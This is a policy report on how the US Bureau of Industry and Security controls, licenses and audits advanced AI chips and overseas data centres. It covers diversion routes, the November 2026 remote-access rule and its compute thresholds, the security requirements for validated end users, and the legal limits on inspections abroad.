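# The US Commerce Department's Capacity to Monitor and Audit Exported AI Chips

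## What Commerce has to check once an AI chip is abroad

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these restrictions. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which goods need a licence, and for which countries, users and uses. It also decides on licence applications and pursues companies that break the rules. The Lokmat Times reported that David Peters, the bureau's head of export enforcement, described this enforcement work to lawmakers as civil and criminal enforcement of US laws on dual-use exports, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

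A licence rests on what the exporter and the buyer promise beforehand. BIS can only learn whether the chips then stay in the right building and serve the right customers by checking, or by relying on someone else who has checked. How much it can check depends on its powers, information and staff, but assessing those requires first knowing what it has to check.

### Chips, data centres and the reasons for control

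An AI chip is a processor that carries out a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a large AI model. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Developers usually need many GPUs, so manufacturers mount several on a board, stack the boards in a rack and wire the racks together. An AI data centre is the building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, described a planned cluster in Malaysia of 500 such racks, containing 36,000 GPUs, for about $2.5 billion, or some $5 million a rack. BIS may therefore have to track a card that fits in a suitcase or a rack that weighs more than a tonne.

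BIS gives military reasons for the controls. Its 2024 rule in the Federal Register listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, mass surveillance and jamming among the possible uses. Its May 2025 guidance added nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's survey. Some evidence suggests that the Chinese military wants the chips. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, cites New York Times reporting that the People's Liberation Army tried to buy Nvidia chips before and after the controls began, for units that develop nuclear weapons, mount cyberattacks and design war games.

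Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models, including civilian ones. If only the Chinese army were of concern, BIS would have to distinguish military users from ordinary ones. Under the wider aim, every Chinese company is of interest, wherever it operates, so much of BIS's work becomes tracing corporate ownership. Several chip rules accordingly apply to any company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

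### Exports, reexports and transfers

An export is usually a shipment out of the United States. A reexport, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2024), is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer takes place within one foreign country. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) describes it as a handover from one person to another, but BIS's later *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines it more broadly as any change in end use or end user. A company that switches its servers from banking work to weapons design has therefore made a transfer, even if the servers stay where they are. Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a licence, and an American-made item stays under US rules however many times its owners resell it.

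Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC relies on Dutch and Japanese tools, and some components come from South Korea (Fortune, 2025). Asian suppliers now account for about 90% of Nvidia's production costs, according to Bloomberg figures published by Tom's Hardware. The United States claims authority over such goods through its foreign direct product rules, which cover items made abroad with US technology, even if they never enter the country.

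US law treats a shipment of chips from Taiwan to Malaysia as a reexport, although the chips may never have been in the United States. Much of the hardware called "exported AI chips" has never passed through an American port or been handled by an American customs officer.

### One server's journey to Malaysia

The Malaysian cluster is a good example because reporters have named the company at each main stage. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, and Aivres, a server builder, supplies the racks. Aolani Cloud owns and operates them in Malaysia, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents the computing power. Nvidia called the arrangement legal provided that the cluster complied with US export controls. Officials can lose sight of a server at every handover even when nobody is hiding anything, so this case is a more useful guide than a smuggling story.

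This can first happen at the sale, because Nvidia often does not sell to the company that will run the chip. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its fiscal 2026 accounts, lists board makers, distributors and contract manufacturers of servers among its direct customers. Two direct customers brought in 36% of that year's revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), based on the same filing. During the year, Nvidia also began sorting sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters instead of by shipping destination. A rack that goes to Malaysia through a Taiwanese manufacturer now counts as a sale to Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers traces to end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for everywhere else.

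Chips also become harder to trace when manufacturers build them into servers abroad. TrendForce reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has a rack plant in the Malaysian state of Johor, so a chip may enter Malaysia as a component and be built into a server there. After that, anyone looking for a particular chip needs the manufacturer's record of which machine it went into.

A shipment can also be diverted on the way. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than the price of three of the racks in the ByteDance deal. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips mentioned in the available documents, and smugglers have good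 reason to leave them out. This is a convincing argument that the totals are too low, but it gives no way to estimate by how much. US officials asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship", as the Malaysian trade minister put it (Fortune, 2025).

After delivery, a server can move again. Trucking it to another warehouse in Johor may count as an in-country transfer, which leaves no customs record because it crosses no border. Moving it out of Malaysia might leave one. But according to TrendForce, Malaysia was still reviewing whether to add American AI chips to its own list of strategic goods when its trade ministry ordered companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping unlisted items. That requirement mostly catches companies that are honest about their shipments. BIS also asks exporters to look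 for warning signs before they ship. One that Morgan Lewis quotes from the May 2025 guidance is an unknown installation address. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers, and a buyer with nowhere to run them is probably not their final user.

Even if a server arrives and stays where it was sent, its owner may be hard to identify. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS found that it has a web of owners who may have ties to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Neither the ties nor the transfers are proven, but the doubts about this one importer's ownership cover hardware worth over 300 times the combined value of the 50 diverted shipments.

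In the last handover, ByteDance's engineers can use the Malaysian racks over a network without owning or touching them. Aolani had already been leasing servers with an older Nvidia chip to ByteDance since February 2025, The Decoder reported, and Nvidia's spokesman said that the export rules allowed such clouds outside controlled countries "by design". The November 2026 rule now requires a licence if a data centre supplies a large enough amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Customers can also bring data in person. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. An official who watched only network traffic into the data centre would have missed most of that data.

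### Three questions for every check

Any check after export, whether a visit, a request for records or a reading from software on the chip, has to establish at least one of three things: whether the chip is where it should be, who is using it, and whether the site is secure against theft and intrusion.

Location is the simplest of these to check. An inspector can confirm it by finding the chip's serial number in the expected rack, but this only shows where the chip was that day.

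To find out who is using an exported chip, BIS has to check the operator's customer accounts and company registers, because inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal the user. It sometimes has to trace ownership through several layers, since a customer with a Singapore address may have a parent company in Beijing. BIS therefore relies on companies to do part of this work. Its May 2025 guidance treats it as a warning sign if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the new policy into effect, made approval depend, among other things, on the Chinese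 recipients screening their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

Security covers threats from people who are neither owners nor customers. A thief can carry cards out of the building. An intruder on the network can run work on the chips or copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained system) without removing any hardware. BIS tied physical and cyber security to market access in 2024, when it opened its validated end user programme to data centres. STR Trade explained that a site that meets the programme's requirements up front can receive chips under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment.

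Commerce can answer one of these questions well and still know very little about the others. The Malaysian cluster could pass a perfect location check while ByteDance was training a model on it. The answers also go out of date at different speeds. A rack weighing more than a tonne may stay in place for years, while an operator can take on a new customer overnight. The best reason for verification after the sale, which C4ADS calls for, is that even a flawless review before shipment can cover only the customers an operator has at the time.

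### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

In October 2022, BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and certain blacklisted companies, and separately on chipmaking equipment. In October 2023, BIS (2023) revised and simplified the definition of a controlled chip. From 17 November that year, it also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself was somewhere else. A seller shipping to Malaysia, for example, therefore had to know who owned the buyer to determine whether the sale needed a licence.

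In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries (Miller Chevalier, 2026), and it added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. In a seemingly administrative change that later caused trouble, BIS also moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned firms, for the most tightly controlled chips, from its old place in the regulations into the new worldwide requirement.

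On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for 18 months. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that the non-enforcement policy required, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

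Exporters, meanwhile, were unsure whether BIS had suspended only the new worldwide requirement or also the older one on Chinese-owned firms, which the new one now included, as lawyers at CM Trade Law explain. On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the older requirement still applied. In June it added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the requirement covered servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves. "Bona fide" data centre operators could keep using their existing hardware until further notice, though Baker McKenzie points out that BIS did not define "bona fide".

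FDD takes the guidance as an admission that American companies had been able to sell an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad for a year. BIS maintains that the requirement had never lapsed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a requirement can remain in force while sellers believe it is gone. FDD has little evidence of how many chips were sold. Orders to Southeast Asia surged, but a boom in data-centre construction there would have raised them anyway. Some hardware that Chinese-owned firms bought in those twelve months may be running abroad without the licence it needed, and auditors have no public count to check it against.

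A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and added controls on overseas data centres. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule, so BIS has to check compliance with a standard it did not draft.

The November rule refers to "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. These are the same chips that earlier rules called AI chips, not a more powerful class. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains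 that the order did not change the legal definition or existing regulations.

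## What an overseas data centre can be required to do

An inspector can check an overseas data centre only against duties that someone has placed on it. The EAR forbid owners anywhere from passing AI chips on to a prohibited country or user, but they set no general security requirements for foreign data centres, such as locking the server room, vetting staff or keeping a list of tenants. BIS imposes duties of that sort as conditions of a licence, or of an advance authorisation that replaces one, so it could not impose them where the chips needed neither.

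A large group of sites therefore has no security duty under US export rules. A company with no Chinese parent can still fill a data centre in Japan or most of Western Europe with GPUs without asking BIS for a licence, so long as it doesn't supply much computing power to Chinese companies. Before 19 November 2026, such companies could also install most hardware in Malaysia or Singapore without asking, because BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for it.

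| Site | Licence for the chips | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Japan or most of Western Europe, no Chinese owner, little computing for Chinese companies | Not needed | None |
| Any country, computing for Chinese companies above the November 2026 threshold | Needed | Conditions of the individual licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, chips shipped since 19 November 2026 | Needed, unless the recipient is a US company | Conditions of the individual licence, if there is one |
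| The same five countries, chips delivered earlier to owners with no Chinese parent | BIS did not enforce a requirement | None |
| Chinese-owned site outside China | Needed, and BIS presumes that it will refuse | Conditions of the individual licence, if there is one |
| China, chips of the H200 class | Needed | The exporter has to describe the site's physical security |

Some Chinese owners of data centres outside China may have bought chips without a licence during the year of confusion over the rules. BIS is letting "bona fide" operators keep using such hardware for now, but has given no timeline (Holland & Knight, 2026). An owner who never obtained a licence has no licence conditions to meet, so an auditor may find fewer written duties at an unlicensed site than at a licensed one.

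### How the November 2026 rule reaches cloud computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent access overseas to AI chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that view in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts this history and interprets the new rule as narrowing BIS's position without overturning it.

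BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer the chips if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will give a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Renting out a server is not itself an export under the rule. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a Singapore reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese company. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

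In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding questions about a data centre's tenants, though it is probably safe if it asks and has no reason to doubt a false but plausible answer. BIS says that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. This is the main duty that the rule places on a site. The rule's summary of the new control does not mention guards, network defences or staff vetting.

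Many US controls exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explain that this control has no such exemption, so it still applies to a covered US-origin chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign server. The control also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian operator buys GPUs for local banks and signs a large Chinese tenant two years later, the original seller may have done nothing wrong, but whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale.

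Covering later customers closes a gap, but it puts the duty on the party that BIS knows least about. An exporter that sells GPUs usually has a compliance department and a relationship with an American supplier to protect. The operator may never have applied to BIS for anything, and no physical event marks the start of its duty.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The rule counts computing power as significant above 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on:

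TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths. Where the results differ, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the speed for ordinary "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia often advertises a figure twice as high, which applies when the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros.

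Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach it.

| Nvidia GPU | Dense speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | GPUs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | about 760 |
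| GPU in a GB200 rack | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 300 |
| GPU in a GB300 rack | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 200 |

An operator could rent four GB200 racks, or 288 GPUs, to a Chinese company and stay just under the threshold, at 11,520,000 TPP. A fifth rack would exceed the threshold. At the price reported for the planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, five racks cost about $25 million. That cluster, with 36,000 GPUs, would come to 1.44 billion TPP, or 120 times the threshold, so even a rough count would show that it was over.

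BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. Its new threshold is cautious compared with the cutoff in the AI Diffusion Rule, at least for any single site. Hardware of exactly 12,000,000 TPP can perform at most 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for training, it would complete about 10^25 operations in a year. The AI Diffusion Rule used a cutoff of 10^26 training operations to decide which models' weights to control, so a tenant just below the new threshold would need about ten years to reach it.

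The threshold is looser for chips spread across many sites. It applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't split a large cluster between two neighbouring buildings and count each one separately. But a Chinese company could presumably rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them crossing the threshold. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model for customers, since each site can answer its own share of the requests. The preamble lists both training and running advanced models as concerns, but the threshold seems to address training better.

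TPP also measures speed rather than an amount of work. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets more computing than one that rents 7,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds the threshold. This helps auditors, because the capacity assigned to a customer at a given time is easier to establish than how much the customer has computed over a year.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer from a D:5 country or Macau, or to all of them together. In the preamble, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" from one of these places. Morrison Foerster describes the total as the computing supplied to "companies" from them, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the hardware that serves such customers from the rest. A data centre with ten unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 100 H100s, is far below the limit if it applies to each tenant.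 If it applies to all of them together, the site is at 15.8 million TPP and needs a licence. The rule is in force, but it is an interim final rule and may still change, so operators have a good reason to raise this with BIS before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that an online shop or a social media company uses to choose what to show each person. BIS says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security. This is sensible to a point, since ranking videos is a large and mostly harmless use of GPUs, and a ban would have cost American suppliers a lot of business.

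The exemption means that counting a Chinese tenant's GPUs is no longer enough to check compliance, because the same GPU can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. ByteDance is an especially hard case, since it runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops its own AI models. If GPUs doing exempt work are not counted, ByteDance would reach the threshold by using 300 of the 36,000 GPUs in the Malaysian cluster, or less than 1%, for other work. The operator would have to know what its largest customer was running on nearly every rack, and cloud customers generally pay to keep that information private.

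### The deadline for existing sites

Some data centres were already supplying Chinese companies with more than the threshold amount when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so a site's compliance depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications.

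The threat is to cut off future supplies of chips. BIS could instead have said that these sites were breaking the law by serving Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster find that the rule does make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. But an operator would have a credible defence to that charge after the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and threatening future supplies avoids part of that argument. The threat should work on an operator that hopes to buy the next generation of GPUs, but less well on one that already has the hardware it needs.

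### New licences for five countries

Unlike the remote-access control, a separate part of the November rule applies based on a data centre's location, whoever its customers are. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover China, Russia and much of the Middle East.

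The rule's licence requirement for the five countries may be more useful to an auditor than its remote-access control, which produces a licence only if someone discloses that they serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Every non-American buyer in the five countries must apply before new chips arrive, and BIS can use the application to demand security measures, customer reports or access for inspectors. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also covers transfers within each country, so moving an old server to a new user in Johor can now require a licence.

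The rule's preamble does not set out a common list of conditions for these licences, and BIS can write different ones for each applicant. Under BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the part of the EAR on licensing procedure, the department withholds information about licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of BIS approves its release. BIS's inspectors can look up what a site has agreed to, but a researcher, neighbouring government or competitor who suspects a problem usually can't.

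### H200-class chips for China

The public conditions are more detailed for data centres inside China. In January 2026, BIS began deciding licence applications for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

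The exporter has to certify a series of things, and several of them concern the site in China:

- The recipient must have know-your-customer procedures that prevent remote access by military users, weapons programmes and parties on US blacklists. The exporter obtains a description of these procedures and passes it to BIS.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
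- A recipient that rents out the chips must not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter must describe the physical security of the site.

The last of these is surprisingly undemanding. BIS's summary calls for "sufficient security procedures", but the regulation requires only a description and doesn't define "sufficient". Reviewers can reject a weak application, but once they approve an application, an auditor has to work from whatever the exporter wrote, so a vague description sets a low standard. The promise about weights is more precise but very hard to check, because weights are a file that anyone with access can copy.

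The customer screening also does not aim to keep out Chinese companies in general. An ordinary Chinese firm may use H200s in Shanghai once a licence has named it as a remote user. If the same firm wants to buy those chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If it wants to rent them there, the company renting them out needs a licence above the November threshold. Each policy makes some sense on its own, because the January rule allows a limited number of older chips into China while the others guard against unlimited use of newer ones elsewhere. Together, they require an auditor to know which route a chip took before deciding whether its user is allowed.

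The exporter must meet two other conditions. First, a laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory may test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip, but it must have its headquarters in the United States, no Chinese control and no financial interest in the deal. Second, the chips must be shipped from the United States, because the January policy covers only those exports and BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from a third country. H200s made in Taiwan therefore have to come to the United States first, unlike most of the hardware in this trade. The test can confirm what the chips are, but it can't show where they go after export.

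Under the volume cap, total exports of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. Nvidia may therefore send one H200 to China for every two it has delivered for use in the United States. BIS can check compliance from sales records without site visits, but the cap applies to the seller's total exports, so inspecting a data centre in China could not show whether Nvidia had exceeded it.

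BIS expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year. It says it will "routinely" confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it thinks appropriate, so BIS alone decides how thorough the checks are.

### The validated end user programme

BIS sets much stricter requirements than any of these for the validated end user programme, which exempts approved sites from needing separate licences. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the existing programme to data centres in October 2024. Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State decide on applications and can ask applicants for a list of current and potential customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

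The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the data-centre authorisation into two forms. A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or one of a short list of close allies. It could build data centres anywhere except in Macau and the D:5 countries. However, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

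A national validated end user could come from almost any country outside Macau and D:5, and needed a separate authorisation for each country in which it operated. Its cap in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. The threshold in the November rule is tiny by comparison, but it marks the point at which an unvetted company has to go to BIS, whereas the cap limited how much hardware a vetted company could run.

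BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set the security baseline for both forms. An operator had to meet the "FedRAMP High" requirements, which US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. An inspector could check some of the physical requirements on foot: the core server areas had to be windowless, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion-detection system with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to detect tampering with the hardware, keep a chain of custody while chips were in transit, and report theft or loss to BIS within 30 days. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could not enter the data centre unescorted.

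The guidelines also required operators to store the most advanced model weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through every interface with access to them. Any interface fast enough to send out all the weights within six months had to be a narrow one built for a specific purpose, such as answering users' queries. Auditors can test an interface against this threshold, which for a one-terabyte model is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home connection.

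Validated end users had to report their chip inventories to BIS twice a year. The regulation and the guidelines set different dates for overlapping reports, 15 January and 15 July in one and 1 February and 1 August in the other. The guidelines asked for chips by type and facility, with an account of those lost, damaged, moved or resold. Applicants also had to agree in writing to on-site reviews by US officials, keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits. BIS could revoke the status of a company that failed to comply.

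One large gap was that universal validated end users, unlike national ones, did not have to list their current customers in their reports. They still had to monitor their users and keep logs, which BIS could request. But BIS would not have routinely received customer names from the companies likely to run the most hardware, so even this standard covered chip location and site security better than it covered who was using the chips.

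The detailed baseline probably no longer applies. The universal and national forms and the guidelines all come from the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule amends the part of the EAR that contains the programme, and it rescinds the worldwide licence requirement along with "other regulatory changes" that the AI Diffusion Rule made. Morrison Foerster single out two provisions that BIS kept, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, and neither belongs to this programme. The simpler 2024 authorisation did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule and has probably survived or been restored. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, which gives the text as it stood in November 2024, has a single data-centre authorisation with no universal or national forms.

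There is no public sign that a data centre ever joined the programme, so its requirements matter less than they might. In May 2026, about 19 months after the programme opened to data centres, BIS's list of validated end users contained five companies, four in China and one in India, all approved under the older general form of the programme. BIS can send an approval letter before it updates the list, so an unpublished approval is possible. A notice called *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* had already given exporters filing codes for shipments to both general and data centre validated end users.

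The most likely explanation is that few companies had a reason to apply. Once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, operators in most countries could buy the same chips without a licence, and large projects in the Gulf went ahead under individual licences. A company that applied would have had to accept guards, audits and staff vetting in return for an exemption it didn't need. Under the November rule, non-American operators in Malaysia and the four other countries now need permission for each new shipment, and they might accept a good deal of inspection to avoid having to get it.

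## What legal authority Commerce has to look inside a foreign data centre

BIS can force an American company to hand over documents, but it has no power to make a Malaysian company let inspectors into its data centre. Its access to data centres abroad depends on promises that companies made in order to get chips, and on foreign governments letting its officers visit. A single site in Johor can involve an American supplier that BIS can subpoena, an owner that accepted inspections as a condition of its licence, and a government that can turn the inspectors away.

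### Records and subpoenas

Most of BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets the Commerce Secretary demand books, records "and any other information" from anyone subject to the act, and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. If the recipient refuses, a federal court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records*, its enforcement office usually first encourages people in the United States to cooperate voluntarily, and compels them if they do not.

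Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, bids and books of account for five years, as the freight company C.H. Robinson explains. The period starts at the latest of several events, including the export and any later reexport or diversion that the company knows about. A supplier that shipped H100s in early 2023 and heard nothing more could therefore delete its files in early 2028, when the GPUs may still be running or may have changed hands. Once BIS has asked for a record, even informally, the holder needs permission to destroy it, so BIS has good reason to ask early.

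These duties reach some companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) record-keeping rules cover people under US jurisdiction who take part in a relevant transaction, and anyone "in the United States or abroad" whom another part of the EAR requires to keep records. A Malaysian operator could fall into the second group, but an American court has little power over a company with no staff, assets or bank accounts in the United States. BIS would mostly have to rely on the company's wish to keep buying chips.

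A foreign subsidiary of an American company is easier to reach because US courts can order the parent to produce documents it controls, wherever they are. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law forbidding disclosure does not remove that power, but such a law can leave a company unable to obey both countries' laws. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

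Customer data has further protection when the cloud provider is American. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a federal agency can use an administrative subpoena to get a customer's name, address, payment details and session times. It needs a court order for most other account records, and generally a warrant for the content the customer stores. BIS could therefore learn fairly easily who pays for a cluster of GPUs, but it would be harder to learn what the customer runs on them.

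The record-keeping rules also fit cloud computing poorly, because they apply to exports and BIS long treated renting out computing power as something other than an export. An operator could argue that it never had to keep its old tenant logs. BIS can demand any logs that still exist, but it can't recover those the operator has deleted.

BIS has more power within American jurisdiction than it uses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), described the bureau's powers as "robust and unique". It found that BIS did not require chip companies' compliance programmes to contain any particular components or undergo outside review, and recommended periodic reviews by outsiders. The evidence came from four American companies whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, a trade with far more small sales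 and resellers than the trade in AI servers, but the recommendation also suits the AI chip trade. BIS could order a review of an American chip designer's sales controls without asking any foreign government, although the review would reveal more about who bought the chips than about what happened to them afterwards.

### What a buyer accepts in return for chips

Licence conditions, such as access for inspectors, bind the licence holder, usually the exporter. The holder must pass them on in writing to the other companies they concern. A careful exporter also puts them in the sales contract, so that it can stop deliveries or support under the contract if the buyer refuses an inspection.

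This arrangement can leave BIS relying on one company's promise about what another will do. Under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter certifies that the Chinese recipient "will employ" rigorous customer screening. If the recipient later stops screening, it violates the licence terms and therefore the EAR, but the only company BIS can easily question may be an exporter that knew nothing about it. The validated end user programme gives BIS a more direct commitment, because the data centre's operator itself agrees in writing to on-site reviews.

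An inspection clause is valuable even if BIS rarely uses it, because a site that refuses an inspection breaches the clause. BIS can act on that breach without evidence of diversion, which it would otherwise need before it could accuse the site of a violation.

The inspection clause only helps if the people who could block an inspection have agreed to it. The company that owns the GPUs often rents space in someone else's building, where the landlord controls the gate, the cameras and the visitor log. Customers who rent computing power from that company have their own contracts, which may promise confidentiality. The exporter therefore has to check that these other contracts allow inspections, though no private contract can bind the host government.

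### On foreign soil

The 2018 act allows BIS to investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law", and it lists pre-licence inspections and post-shipment verifications among the bureau's powers. The law it replaced more explicitly authorised Commerce officers to carry out both kinds of check "outside the United States" for items licensed for export (U.S. Code, 2017).

Either wording settles only what American law permits. Under international law, a state can't exercise police powers on another state's territory without consent, a principle the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A BIS officer in Malaysia therefore can't search a server hall, seize a rack or make a technician answer questions, and can visit only if both the company and the Malaysian government agree.

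Some governments give that consent by letting the US embassy arrange visits directly with companies, while others expect notice or send their own officials along. The host country's police can also get a warrant and seize the servers, which BIS can't do. But they need to suspect a breach of local law, such as a false customs declaration, and breaking the terms of a US export licence is usually not a crime in the country where it happens.

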